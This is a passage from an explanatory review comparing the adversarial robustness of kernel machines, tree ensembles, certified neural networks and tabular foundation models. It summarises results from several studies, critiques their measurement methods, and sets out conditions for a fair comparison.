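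Logistic regression was also less accurate on unaltered images. On Fashion-MNIST, the Gaussian version classified 87.0% of them correctly, compared with 90.5% for LeNet and 93.6% for WideResNet. The adversarially trained version scored 88.4% on KMNIST, seven percentage points below an ordinary LeNet.

For ridge regression, Yadav and colleagues varied the kernel between the Laplacian, which has a sharp peak, and the Gaussian, which is smooth. Smoother kernels gave lower robust accuracy on three of the four datasets, which is unexpected because a smoother score would seem harder to change. The sharper kernels may have made the models more robust, or they may have made the gradient a less useful guide for the attack.

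### Results on harder images

The kernel machines' advantage was smaller on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs of classes, such as deer against trucks. Kernel machines beat the fully connected network on four of the five pairs, by up to four percentage points. LeNet, a convolutional network, was about as robust as the kernel machines under L2 and more robust under L∞. These results contradict the paper's statement that kernel machines were consistently more robust than convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

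On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, the best model was a recursive feature machine with a Gaussian kernel. Feature learning raised its accuracy on unaltered images from 62.6% to 82.5%, but lowered its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 34.4% to 21.3%. At 2/255, it still raised robust accuracy slightly. Which version is more robust therefore depends on the perturbation budget, as it did for the networks on KMNIST.

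Yadav and colleagues provide no certificates, so a stronger attack could lower any of the robust accuracies they report. They acknowledge that their main attacks were designed for neural networks and may overstate the robustness of kernel machines, though they consider this unlikely.

### Why other researchers found SVMs fragile

According to Yadav and colleagues, a 2021 thesis by Wang found that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust. Han and Rubinstein reported that SVMs with narrow kernels resisted gradient descent attacks, but their improved attack fooled some of these SVMs on every image.

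These findings can be consistent with the newer ones, because an SVM can be more robust than an ordinary neural network and still not be robust enough to rely on. On Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 20/255, the Gaussian SVM's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 8.3%, which most people would call fragile, while LeNet's fell to 0.2%. The kernel and the loss also matter, since at the same budget the Laplacian SVM kept 34.8% accuracy and Laplacian logistic regression kept 48.2%. A statement about the robustness of "kernel machines" is therefore too broad unless it specifies the kernel and loss.

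### Certified trees and certified networks

Tree ensembles perform much better when the models compared are trained for robustness. Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted trees to minimise a bound on the worst-case loss, then bounded the trees' robust error.

| Dataset | L∞ budget | Robust error, at most | Robust accuracy, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 23.2% | 76.8% |
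| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 74.7% | 25.3% |

They describe these errors as competitive with those of convolutional networks that also had robustness guarantees in 2019. This comparison is fairer than one between a certified result and an attack result, because both results are guarantees. It still depends on how tight each guarantee is, so it ranks the models by what researchers could prove, which may differ from their true robustness.

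MNIST probably suits trees unusually well. Most of its pixels are nearly black or white, with values close to 0 or 1. A change of 0.3 cannot move such a pixel across a threshold at 0.5, so it does not affect the outcome of a split there. Colour photographs contain many intermediate values, which may be one reason the guarantee on CIFAR-10 is so much weaker, even for changes of only about 0.03.

Researchers now certify neural networks on much harder tasks. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) report results for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at an L2 distance of 0.14. Randomized smoothing, with 2,000 runs of the network per image, certified 70.1% of predictions, and 56.1% of all images were both certified and correctly classified. They compare this with a deterministic method from 2023 that needs one run per image and achieved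 35.0% certified accuracy with a different network.

Their own method replaces most of the smoothing work with a test that takes one run of the network. Choosing the predicted class brings the total to 51 runs. The test approved 56.1% of predictions, but its guarantee is weaker. On average, at most 5% of future inputs will be ones where an attacker has changed the prediction and the test still approves it, so approval does not prove that a particular prediction is unchanged.

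These figures are not directly comparable with the tree results. An ordinary ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values, so an L2 certificate of 0.14 guarantees an L∞ distance of only 0.14/√150,528, or about 0.0004. That is less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. However, no study cited here has certified a tree ensemble or an SVM on ImageNet at any distance.

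### Kernel machines on tabular data

Yadav and colleagues also tested ridge regression, a recursive feature machine and a fully connected network on three tabular datasets. They used CaFA, the attack designed to keep altered records valid. The table shows accuracy after the final repair step.

| Dataset | Budget | Neural network | Ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
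| Phishing | none | 94.8% | 92.6% | 95.2% |
| Phishing | 0.01 | 42.0% | 31.1% | 63.5% |
| Phishing | 0.075 | 31.5% | 32.2% | 41.8% |
| Bank marketing | none | 87.8% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Bank marketing | 0.01 | 84.3% | 85.7% | 75.0% |
| Bank marketing | 0.075 | 64.6% | 85.9% | 70.8% |
| Adult (income) | none | 84.3% | 72.4% | 80.8% |
| Adult (income) | 0.01 | 64.2% | 51.2% | 38.0% |
| Adult (income) | 0.075 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 30.4% |

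They conclude that kernel machines were more robust on the phishing and bank data, while the neural network was more robust on the income data. But neither kernel machine beat the network at every budget on both the phishing and bank data. Someone choosing a model before seeing the results could easily have picked a less robust one.

The percentages also cover only the records that obeyed the rules after the attack, and this set can differ between models and budgets. This probably explains why ridge regression's accuracy on the phishing data rose slightly when the budget increased. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because an attacker with a larger budget can still make every change that a smaller budget allows.

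This experiment included no tree ensembles. Yadav and colleagues name a comparison with gradient-boosted trees on tabular data as future work.

### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models, a new competitor to tree ensembles, are neural networks pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables. To classify a new record, the model takes the user's labelled records as part of its input, and its weights stay fixed.

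*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) attacks two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, and compares them with XGBoost, a random forest and five neural networks designed for tabular data. The three datasets cover loans, phishing addresses and the survival of intensive-care patients. The attack follows gradients first and, where that fails, runs a slower evolutionary search. It tries to keep the altered records valid.

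On the loan data, the foundation models TabPFNv2 and TabICL kept 8.5% and 10.2% accuracy under attack. STG, the most robust of the specialised models, kept 52.6%, and adversarial training raised this to 81.5%. Replacing some of a foundation model's labelled records with attacked versions raised its accuracy from 9.9% to 41.2% in the best case on this dataset. Djilani and colleagues conclude that foundation models are as vulnerable as trees and other neural networks, and sometimes more so.

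The researchers' measure of accuracy counts only records whose true class is positive, so a model that predicted "positive" for every record would score 100% under any attack. The models also learned from different amounts of data, because they limited the foundation models to 10,000 labelled records and took the specialised models ready-made from an existing benchmark. Comparisons with trees need extra care because the gradient stage of the attack gets no useful direction from a tree ensemble.

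An attacker can also use a foundation model as the substitute model. Djilani and colleagues found that adversarial examples made this way often fooled random forests and XGBoost. The attacker needs relatively little data and does not have to train a substitute from scratch.

By contrast, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) seems to show a neural network being more robust than a tree ensemble. On 49 datasets, the neural network TabPFN had a higher average score than the tree ensemble XGBoost under all eight kinds of interference, although one of the differences was too uncertain to rule out a tie. But the interference included changes such as poisoned training data and distorted features, and the study did not search for the nearest adversarial example.

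TabPFN also scored higher than XGBoost before any attack, 0.854 against 0.828. Under one kind of poisoning, TabPFN's score fell less than XGBoost's, by 0.026 against 0.046. Under one kind of feature distortion, XGBoost's score fell less, by 0.032 against 0.044, but was still lower than TabPFN's. A higher score under attack can simply reflect higher accuracy on clean data.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

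A fair comparison of model families should meet the following conditions:

- **Same data.** All models should learn from the same training records and face attacks on the same test inputs, with features on the same scale.
- **Same permitted changes.** The distance, the budgets and any rules on valid records should match. Several budgets are better than one, because the ranking can reverse, as it did on KMNIST.
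- **Similar clean accuracy.** If one model is much more accurate before the attack, a report should give both its robust accuracy and its loss of accuracy. Testing only inputs that every model classifies correctly, as Kantchelian and colleagues did, also removes this difference, but it leaves out the harder inputs.
- **Comparable training.** Ordinary models should compete with ordinary models, and robustly trained models with others trained for the same budget. The tuning should have the same goal for every family.
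- **Both bounds.** Each model needs a suitable attack and a certificate, unless an exact method is available.

The last condition determines whether the models can be ranked. For example, if a tree ensemble's exact robust accuracy is 71%, and certificates and attacks bound a network's between 74% and 78%, the network is more robust on those inputs. If they bound an SVM's between 55% and 83%, the SVM cannot be ranked against either model, because its range contains the ensemble's value and the network's entire range.

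The tools for such a study already exist for small tasks. On the digits 2 and 6, a MILP solver can compute the exact robust accuracy of a tree ensemble, and a complete verifier can do the same for a small ReLU network. For a Gaussian SVM, SAVer or SDVer can give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and gradient attacks from many starting points can give an upper bound. The budgets should include some small enough for the SVM certificates to succeed and some large enough for the attacks to succeed on every model.
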